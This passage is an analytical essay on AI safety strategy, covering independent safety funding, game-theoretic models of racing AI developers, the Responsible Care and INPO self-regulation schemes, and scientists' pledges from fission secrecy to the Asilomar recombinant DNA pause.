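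The following January, in a talk whose notes MIRI (2014) also published, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that culture and communication separated MIRI from other researchers more than difficult reasoning did. He suggested starting with the harm that badly engineered systems already cause, then arguing that it will grow as people rely on them more. Muehlhauser had drafted something similar, but said that framing didn't excite some people.

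### What independence adds, and its price

When developers employed hardly anyone to work on safety, a donor could justify funding a separate organisation simply because it did that work. Now that developers have safety teams, the case for independent safety funding also depends on who pays for the work and what people can't do or say because of that funding.

The most obvious argument for funding safety separately is conflict of interest. A company that earns money by releasing a model also decides whether the model is safe to release, and every precaution competes with its other work for staff and computers. A 2024 news report by Kahn, listed by headline in the Gwern.net index *'AI safety' tag*, said, citing sources, that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power for work on the most dangerous kind of AI and never delivered it. Sincere concern about safety is not enough either. According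 to *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, it is important that a company's leaders and best researchers believe in the danger, but a reliable organisation needs other things too.

Donors are few, and they have interests too. SIAI depended so heavily on Peter Thiel that much of it could have closed if he had changed his mind. Karnofsky's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic shows that people also move between funders and developers. An organisation that takes no money from developers may still hesitate to offend the one foundation that supports it. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) who were asked about the safety movement's mistakes mentioned insularity, too little independent thought, and support for leading AI companies that fed a race between them. These were individual opinions without a consensus, but they suggest that outside money doesn't guarantee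 independent views. Having several unconnected funders would help more than having one generous funder.

Independent funders can also pay for work that no company profits from, such as a theory for machines that do not exist yet, or a finding that a whole type of product is too dangerous to sell. The amount of this work depends on whether problems show up early. Alignment Newsletter's *AN #80* summarised AI Impacts' conversations with four researchers who expected safety to come "by default" and thought sudden jumps in ability unlikely. If they are right, customers will complain about small failures and companies will have reason to fix the causes before anything worse happens. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he would be far more hopeful if he expected a series of gradually worsening accidents. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that safety will not be solved on its own or by an automated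 "AI scientist", which contradicts Karnofsky's later hope that AI systems will do much of the research.

A donor who pays for safety may also relieve the developer of a cost it ought to bear. Suppose a developer would have spent $10 million on testing a model, and donors give a charity $4 million to run some of the same tests. If the developer then cuts its own budget to $6 million, the model receives no more testing than before, and the donors have in effect given the developer $4 million. Car makers pay for their own crash tests, and it is hard to see why charity should pay for AI companies' tests. This objection is strong for routine product testing but weak for work that no developer would have paid for, where a donor's money is more likely to add something.

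Of the advantages of separate funding, the freedom to publish bad news is the hardest for a company's own researchers to match. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Ishual and Bagiński, claims that many people who join AI companies to make them safer regard the present race as unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban, and it urges them to say so openly. Staff who do so can lose their salary or their friendly relations with colleagues. *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* includes one person's recollection of a team where raising AGI safety over lunch was a faux pas, because colleagues heard it as a distraction and a slight on work they cared about. That team was not building anything much like AGI, so the account is better evidence of ordinary office manners than of censorship. But people who hesitate to raise a worry over lunch are unlikely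 to make it public.

Outsiders can speak more freely, but they often have less to report. They may only get to test the version of a model that the company sells, without seeing how the company trained it or which versions it abandoned, and they rarely have enough computing power to build a comparable one. Karnofsky's argument that some safety work needs a frontier company's models and users applies here. If the company grants outsiders special access, it can also withdraw it, which again gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Independent money solves this only if outsiders also have a right of access that the company cannot cancel.

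### Two items on one list

In June 2012 the institute was offering donors both strategies. A series of posts titled *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* set out what it could do with their money. One of them, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, called this work a key part of the institute's strategy. Its writer did not think it obvious that the institute should host the team that eventually built Friendly AI, but thought that working towards such a team would be useful anyway, because it would make the organisation more effective and attract capable, trustworthy people.

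Another instalment, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, proposed using conversations and introductory papers to reach a few highly competent people whose work bore directly on AGI. It named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, the neuroscientist Henry Markram and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The institute was also studying scientists who had given up dangerous research, to find out what had persuaded them to stop. One commenter thought the outreach was a very good idea because Google was much more likely than the institute to develop powerful AI.

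Other commenters thought one item could undermine the other. One warned that if experts took the institute for cranks, its outreach would discredit safety itself, so poor research would do more harm than none. Another called the plan propaganda to make competitors slow down, and remarked that organisations take advice more readily from their customers than from their rivals. This conflict is real, because a group that publishes research and isn't trying to build AGI can urge others to be careful more credibly than one that hopes to build the first AGI itself.

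Otherwise, persuading developers to care about safety and funding safety research mostly help each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leading developer will be willing to use a safe method and, independently, a 10% chance that anybody will have found one. The chance of both is 3%. Doubling either chance doubles the result, and persuasion becomes three times as valuable if the chance of having a method rises to 30%. This is what Tallinn meant when he expected safety-minded developers to want safety tools. It is also why a donor should care whether willingness or a method is scarcer at the time.

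MIRI's answer to that question has changed. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists promoting cooperation as a priority, and a reader asked whether the institute would do better to support enhancing human intelligence than to seek a halt to AI progress. *The Problem* gives the view of MIRI's research scientists that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. If they are right, no safe method will be ready in time, and the best use of persuasion is to buy time, a use Yudkowsky rated very low in 2011. A halt of any length would need nearly every developer to take part, including those who think MIRI is wrong.

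## The case that a commitment needs checks and penalties

Researchers who want AI to benefit everyone may have no say in what their employers build it to do. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised this objection to SIAI's plans in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He argued that the corporations and governments that build the largest systems will also choose those systems' values, with corporations choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power. Even if a researcher made the crucial discovery with the best intentions, he argued, wealthy organisations would get hold of it because the researcher would publish it, sell it or already work for them. He expected the most powerful AI to run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

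Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* called regulation unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to be able to make AI friendly. Yudkowsky also expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor developers and enforce the rules, much as governments already restrain companies that make cars or household chemicals. When SIAI asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, he wrote one.

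Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, added that SIAI was unlikely to beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense to advanced AI, and that if it did, the American government would take over the project. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, faced threats of prison if he continued or publicised the work. But Hibbard also noted that cryptographers went on to publish many papers and that the government more or less gave up trying to stop them, which weakens the precedent.

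In this argument, governments are both regulators and dangerous builders of AI, and a law that binds companies may exempt the state's own projects. Hibbard's trust in the public is also in some tension with his 2005 prediction that anybody campaigning to stop others from building AI would probably lose, because voters would gain so much from more intelligent systems. Voters would give up less under inspections than under a ban, so he could be right about both.

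Hibbard blamed the organisations' narrow aims. But a developer that sincerely wants to avoid a catastrophe may also break its promise because it doubts its rival will keep the same one.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers are racing to build a powerful system, and winning is worth 10. Each can be careful or hasty. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and two developers who behave alike each win half the time. If one or both are hasty, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, and each developer loses a further amount, L. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to calculate exactly when a promise to be careful holds.

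Two careful developers each have an expected payoff of 5. A hasty developer facing a careful one gets the prize 80% of the time and suffers the loss L the other 20%, for an expected payoff of 8 − 0.2L. Its careful rival gets no prize and runs the same risk of disaster. Two hasty developers each win half as often as a lone hasty one, so each can expect 4 − 0.2L.

| One developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
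|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | −0.2L |
| Hasty | 8 − 0.2L | 4 − 0.2L |

If L is 10, a developer with a careful rival gets 5 by being careful and 6 by being hasty. With a hasty rival, it gets −2 by being careful and 2 by being hasty. Haste is better whatever the rival does, so both developers are hasty and each gets 2, although each would have got 5 if both had kept a promise to be careful. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, and this one has it whenever L is below 15.

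When L is above 15, a developer that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to keep a promise as long as it expects the other to keep it. Supporters of a bare commitment are partly right about this case, since the developers need confidence in each other but no penalty. But a developer that expects its rival to be hasty will still be hasty too, however large L is, because it would lose the prize by being careful without making anyone safer.

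This last result assumes that a second hasty developer adds no danger. If it added an independent 20% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would rise to 36%, and once L passed 20, care would be best whatever the rival did. A developer that says its rivals would build the dangerous system anyway is therefore making a factual claim about how much risk its own system would add.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general rule for how much confidence an assurance game requires. Each developer compares the expected payoffs of care and haste, given the probability p that its rival will be careful. In this example, care pays if p is greater than 4/(1 + 0.2L). At L = 20, each developer must think its rival at least 80% likely to be careful, while at L = 95, 20% is enough. Developers therefore need less trust in each other when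 the disaster would be worse, provided that both believe in the disaster. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 5% instead of 20% will race against a careful rival unless L is above 90.

A penalty for haste can partly substitute for trust. At L = 10, haste gains 1 against a careful rival, so an expected penalty of at least 1 makes mutual care stable, meaning that neither developer gains by abandoning it. Haste gains 4 against a hasty rival, so an expected penalty above 4 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game at L = 20, an expected penalty of 2 halves the trust each developer needs in the other, from 80% to 40%.

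The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one hasty developer in ten, an expected penalty of 4 requires a fine of 40, which is four times the value of the prize and may be more than a company has. If they catch eight in ten, a fine of 5 is enough. The fine also has to be for haste rather than for causing a disaster, because a developer destroyed in the disaster cannot pay.

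Repetition can replace an outside penalty. Suppose L is 10, the developers run the same race repeatedly, and each permanently stops taking care once the other cheats. Cheating then gains a developer 1 in the current race and loses it 3 in every later one, so it brings no net gain if each race has at least a one-in-four chance of being followed by another. This works only if each developer can find out that the other cheated. It also fails if one race settles everything, as Yudkowsky and others expected of the first AGI.

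Larger groups are less likely to keep a promise unanimously. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise, all ten keep it only about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance that all ten keep it, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. If one hasty developer is enough to cause the disaster, a promise that nearly everybody keeps may still fail to prevent it.

### What the published race models add

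In the game above, developers can only choose between care and haste. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, lets each team choose any level of caution, s, from 0 to 1. Each team also has a random skill between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest skill minus caution builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

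They then looked for the level of caution at which no team gains by changing its own. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, a slight cut in caution raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. With n teams, it also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full caution if that exceeds 1.

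With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, two teams choose a caution of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, while five teams still run a 60% risk. The model does not include penalties. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. They also mentioned agreements to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow, but did not say how anyone would enforce them.

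The model's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's skill and their own. With two teams, the highest enmity and μ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows anybody's skill. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a weak team takes chances to compensate. If both know both, the risk is 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind neglects safety to stay ahead.

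This does not necessarily count against verification, which lets outsiders check whether a promise is being kept. The dangerous information in the model concerns skill, while an inspector needs to know about precautions. An inspector could certify that a developer has completed its tests without disclosing how strong its system is. In practice, though, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a test for dangerous abilities also measures how capable the system is.

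Askell and colleagues, all three of whom were at OpenAI, asked what would make companies cooperate. As a deliberate worst case, they assumed that companies care only about profit and that being first is worth at least a moderate amount. They listed five things that help, each of which corresponds to something in the two-developer game:

- more confidence that the rival will be careful
- a bigger reward when both are careful
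- a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone
- a smaller gain for one that is hasty alone
- a worse result when both are hasty

They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't compete by cutting back on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. They doubted that these pressures were strong enough in AI, because customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, the harm often falls on third parties, and companies can move abroad if one country regulates them strictly. They recommended correcting false beliefs about the race, doing joint research, opening development to oversight, and rewarding high standards or punishing low ones. The first two fit a shared commitment without enforcement, and the last two amount to checks and penalties.

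They admitted that real companies do not simply cooperate or defect. Two laboratories may honestly disagree about whether six weeks of testing met an agreement to test "adequately", and the one that feels cheated may retaliate against a rival that thinks it kept its word.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) included penalties in a model of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Being careful slightly lowers a developer's payoff in each round. Hasty developers work one and a half times as fast, but lose their winnings if there is a disaster. At this speed, developers learn to be careful by themselves if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, the group gains more in total from haste. Between these figures, everyone would do better if all were careful,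 but copying the most successful developers leads the group into haste.

In the version of the model with commitments, two developers can agree before a race to be careful, and the agreement stands only if both accept. If one cheats, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed, or an outside institution can slow it down instead. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refused to sign. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that signed, kept their word and punished cheats became the most common. When punishing slowed the victim as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then raced anyway. Penalizing all haste, with no option to refuse, also suppressed haste in the low-risk cases where the group would have gained from speed.

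Han and colleagues concluded that voluntary pledges with penalties avoid over-regulation, but they reached this result by assuming that a disaster harms only the hasty developer. A one-in-three chance of failure may be a fair gamble for a company that would lose only its own winnings, but not if the failure kills bystanders. When bystanders are at risk, the main weakness of a pledge is that developers can refuse to sign it. In the main version of the model, developers have less reason to refuse partly because signatories race against anyone who won't sign. That threat would make a catastrophe more likely, although Han and colleagues reported similar results when willing signatories stayed careful even against non-signatories.

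### Responsible Care, a pledge without penalties

The American chemical industry has tried something close to a commitment without checks or penalties. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's design and measures its effects. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company had a reason to want the others to behave well.

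The CMA had about 180 members, and each had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes" without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. The CMA could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of penalties was partly due to competition law, which limits how far rival companies may punish one another.

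A voluntary commitment without checks and penalties can attract the wrong members, because a dirty company may join to hide among clean ones. Members may also adopt the paperwork and skip the effort. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, pointed out that the whole industry often bears the cost of failure, so the company that causes it bears only a small part. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in an Australian study of Responsible Care.

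King and Lenox could test whether this happened because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

Firms that polluted more than their size and business would predict were more likely to join. Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sector. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than two. This gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did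 harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A defender could argue that Responsible Care raised expectations of every company, and King and Lenox suggested it might have drawn attention to the companies outside it. They also thought members might report their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. In an interview for the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

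Later studies disagree. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) grouped their result with King and Lenox's, among those that found voluntary programmes counter-productive, but listed others that found them effective. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, looked at 2,963 plants and found that membership improved safety. The results may differ because an accident shuts the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution harms the neighbours. An AI catastrophe would also harm the developer, which makes the accident result the more encouraging comparison, but chemical companies have had many accidents to learn from and AI developers have had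 no catastrophes.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, became stricter over time. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at 1,460 plants. Outsiders had used public data to find a weakness in the programme, and the industry tightened its rules afterwards. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King mentioned a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

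### INPO, a pledge with inspectors

American nuclear operators built a stricter scheme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and gave it the authority to pressure them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described the arrangement and counted 27 members. The operators accepted it because they recognised that any one company's conduct affects all the others.

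The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams into each plant, including experienced staff lent by other operators. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. According to slides published by CSIS, an American policy institute, the reviews are intrusive, and when a plant does badly, INPO follows up with the company's managers and, if necessary, its board. This pressure can lead to new leadership or a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and after a review by senior executives the industry gave it more authority. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, insurance rates and independence from both its members and the regulator among the reasons it works.

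INPO does not publish its reports, so inspectors can tell a plant's management about its faults without telling everyone else, which fits the lesson of the race models. But outsiders also can't test the grades as King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, and because INPO inspects every American plant, there is no uninspected group for comparison. The evidence that INPO works is mostly case studies, above all a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, and the judgement of people in the industry. Askell and colleagues reported that observers generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, but this is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

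Even if American reactors did become much safer, inspections by other operators may not be the main reason. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, noted that INPO had far fewer companies to manage than the chemical industry did and that regulation had reduced economic competition between them. An operator that shared a safety lesson had less reason to fear losing business. The scheme was also backed by the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice took its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

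Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, gives more weight to insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, reactor owners in effect insure one another, so an accident at one plant costs them all money. He thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, a plant that left INPO would have to close, so membership is voluntary in name only. Jeff Place of INPO was more modest about its role. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), he gave plant staff most of the credit and described INPO as one of several bodies that helped.

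These rival explanations matter for AI because a new inspectorate would have to work without most of the conditions that INPO had. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no law makes them insure each other. All the explanations are compatible with the two-developer game, since weak competition reduces the gain from haste, and the regulator and the insurers increase the penalty for it.

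A commission investigating the 2010 BP oil spill considered an industry inspection body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted such a body to supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it (Claims Journal, 2010).

In April 2026, Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining INPO. TerraPower did join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. The older operators committed after an accident that frightened the whole industry, and a company founded decades later may feel no such obligation. A pledge among today's leading AI developers could fail in the same way if a new company caught up with them.

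### When a pledge is likely to hold

King's Tuck article names several features of programmes that work. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, they judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and they give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. Combined with the games and the two industries, this suggests that a pledge among AI developers is likely to hold under these conditions:

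- Every developer able to cause the disaster has signed, and newcomers have to sign before they can compete.
- The promise names a result or an action that people can check. "We will test responsibly" is as vague as the chemical industry's promise to reduce waste. "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for help with biological weapons" is not.
- The inspectors don't work for the developer, can see its unreleased systems and understand them. King and Lenox called such people "informed outsiders" and thought a state agency, private certifiers, campaigners or the press might do the job.
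- A developer expects to lose more by cheating than it gains, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
- The penalty comes early enough to prevent the disaster. A regulator that can stop a training run meets this condition, and a court that awards damages afterwards may not.
- The developers believe in the danger and expect to deal with each other again.
- Somebody can change the rules as the technology changes, without needing every member's consent.

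A commitment can do without penalties more easily than it can do without inspection. A few developers that all fear the same disaster may need inspectors but no fines, since each only wants to know that the others are careful. Large fines can make up for weak belief in the danger, but they do nothing if nobody can detect a lapse. Even the most sincere developer may start to cut corners if it cannot tell what its rivals are doing.

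Inspection is also where AI differs most from nuclear power. INPO's experienced operators knew what a well-run reactor looked like. Askell and colleagues warned that even people who understand an AI system in detail may find it extremely difficult to measure how safe it is. An inspector can check that a laboratory ran its tests but can't be sure that the tests would have caught a danger. A pledge with inspectors therefore still needs technical safety research to develop better tests.

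Paying the inspectors is a smaller problem. Nuclear operators pay for INPO, and AI developers could pay for an inspectorate through a compulsory levy, provided that no developer could choose its inspector or withhold its share after a bad report. Donors would then not have to pay for routine checks, but they might still have to fund the campaign to create the inspectorate, since Hibbard's public movement would need money before any law or levy existed.

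## What scientists' collective pledges have achieved

Scientists have more than once agreed among themselves to hold back dangerous work before any government required it. These agreements test the hope behind the 2011 proposals that changing researchers' norms would change what the field builds. None began with inspectors or penalties, which help hold people to a pledge.

### Physicists and the secret of fission

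In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow and somebody could make a bomb. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject so that German laboratories could not read their results. They would give up the credit for publishing first, which matters a great deal in an academic career.

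Enrico Fermi, who was running similar experiments at Columbia, wanted to publish. One weekend in March he argued about it with Szilard and Edward Teller, was outvoted two to one, and agreed to go along. A day or two later they heard that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published. Joliot would not join the ban, and with one capable laboratory outside it, the agreement ended and the Columbia physicists published too.

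Szilard did better once the war had begun. In 1940 physicists at Columbia measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, which determines whether a reactor can use it to slow them down. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and by his account Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side, and the figure was not published. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same measurement and got a misleading result, and the Germans gave up on graphite.

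The Columbia figure might have alerted them to the mistake. This episode is the best evidence that the physicists' silence changed what anybody built, but it isn't conclusive, because another German physicist traced the problem to impurities and the army seems to have decided that pure graphite would cost too much.

Even in 1940 the physicists' self-censorship was patchy. In May Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, asked Szilard about a letter Turner had written to the *Physical Review* on how a reactor might turn ordinary uranium into a new bomb material. Turner held the letter back, but the next month two physicists in California published the first step of that process in the same journal. The physicist Gregory Breit then worked with the journal's editor, John Tate, on a system for stopping such papers. The historian Spencer Weart, drawing on archives and interviews, found that the physicists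 took more than a year to make their self-censorship fairly complete.

After that, withholding research from publication worked well. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that when Seaborg's group discovered plutonium, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war. American scientific bodies later announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's journals, and TIME reported that so little open research remained that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice.

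The second attempt had advantages that the first lacked. The participants had a common enemy, they could stop most American papers by controlling one journal, and their government was beginning to fund and classify the research. But the secrecy inadvertently alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

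The physicists stopped publishing but did not give up the bomb. In 1939 Szilard had helped write Albert Einstein's letter that drew President Roosevelt's attention to it. The pledge could at most slow a rival. After the war, veterans of the American project argued that secrecy could hardly do even that for long, because Soviet scientists could discover the same facts. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes their view that secrecy would only slightly impede another nuclear power.

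People who worry about AI have often cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a case study that Katja Grace wrote to check whether this story was true. Toby Ord (2022) also studied the bomb's development for lessons about other technologies, but he warned against relying on it as a guide, since a second such project might go quite differently. The lesson about Joliot still seems safe to apply, because it depends only on more than one group being able to do the work.

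### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists went further in 1974 by giving up experiments. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment of that kind after a colleague objected.

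In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method and had as much to lose from a delay as anyone.

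The pause held for about seven months, and no laboratory is known to have broken it. Few laboratories could do the work yet, and Cohen controlled one of the most useful tools, a small ring of bacterial DNA that carries new genes into a cell. He asked laboratories that wanted it to accept limits on its use. The letter listed specific experiments, so colleagues could tell whether somebody had done one. It also promised an international meeting to decide what came next, so nobody was giving up a line of research for good.

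About 150 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now argued for lifting the pause, and Joshua Lederberg feared that recommendations would become law. Lawyers in the audience pointed out that scientists could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. Nearly everyone voted to let most experiments resume with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous work.

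In June 1976, less than a year and a half after the Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines based on the conference's recommendations and made them a condition of its grants, so researchers who broke them risked losing funding. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed its clones and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's permission, and NIH took away some of his funding.

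These rules did not apply to company laboratories without NIH money. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover them and passed none, but many companies said they would follow the NIH rules voluntarily. NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as experiments found no special danger.

The pause in recombinant DNA experiments is the strongest case for a norm among researchers, because the people who could do the dangerous experiments stopped. But the pause was brief, and biologists had produced human insulin in bacteria by 1978. It changed the timing of the work and the precautions around it more than what the field later made. It also had no effect on states that wanted weapons. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while its government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

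The Asilomar norm became binding because one organization funded most of the people it covered. AI has no such funder. A government agency can attach conditions to a professor's grant, but the companies that build the largest AI systems pay for them with investors' money and their own revenue.

### What AI researchers thought in 2014

AI researchers had little to build a similar norm on. GiveWell interviewed two well-known professors in 2014 to find out why the field paid so little attention to long-term risk. One was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", left him with the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested in where major advances would lead.

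GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records Russell's explanations for why AI researchers were reluctant to take up safety. They associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, and many took warnings as attacks on their field by people afraid of technology. They also had more immediate problems to work on, and no international body could set standards for everyone. Russell thought they misunderstood the trade-off. In his view, society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it looked safe, so reckless deployment could deprive the field of all the benefits it hoped for.

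He also doubted that goodwill would be enough. A small improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars, and he expected a race to improve and deploy powerful AI once it existed, with regulators struggling to keep up.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University gave a more favourable account of his colleagues, saying they were concerned about the risks to society and considered safety research legitimate (GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014). Much of the safety work he described was about nearer problems, such as robots that behave erratically because of a coding error. He saw no evidence that a machine was likely to improve itself in a runaway chain reaction. CALO, a DARPA-funded learning assistant he had worked on, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks.

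The two professors therefore agreed that safety was worth studying but disagreed about what the danger was. Both thought money was part of the problem. Dietterich said that funding agencies cared less about safety than about making AI more capable, and that grants would probably draw academics into safety research. Russell wanted about a dozen researchers to spend a week or two away together working out a technical framework. He thought DARPA or the National Science Foundation was unlikely to fund the subject before that happened. A private donor would therefore probably have to pay first.

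The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had already tried discussion without funding a few years earlier, when it convened a panel on long-term risks. Russell said the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to worry about yet. Dietterich, who had been on the panel, found it interesting but said it had produced few concrete results.

### Puerto Rico and the Musk grants

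In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new charity run by volunteers, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. The meeting produced an open letter recommending more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signers included Russell, Dietterich, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, all three founders of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

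The signatories asked for additional research and did not commit to delaying or abandoning any of their own. The research document that went with the letter covered loss of control as one subject among many and quoted the earlier panel's scepticism about machines rapidly improving themselves.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gave two readings of the signatures. If the signatories really thought loss of control was worth researching, that was a reason to take it more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then people well placed to examine the danger were not doing so, which was also a reason for concern. Since both readings supported the same conclusion, the signatures can't have been very strong evidence for it.

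LeCun's later comments show how little a signature could mean. At a symposium that December, he said he didn't want to talk about human-level intelligence because he did not know what the term meant. He also saw no reason to build a survival instinct into a machine. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared such worries to planning for travel to Alpha Centauri. Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that Ng was glad others were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. Conn, writing for FLI, thought most researchers by then accepted that safety deserved early attention, even if they were not worried themselves.

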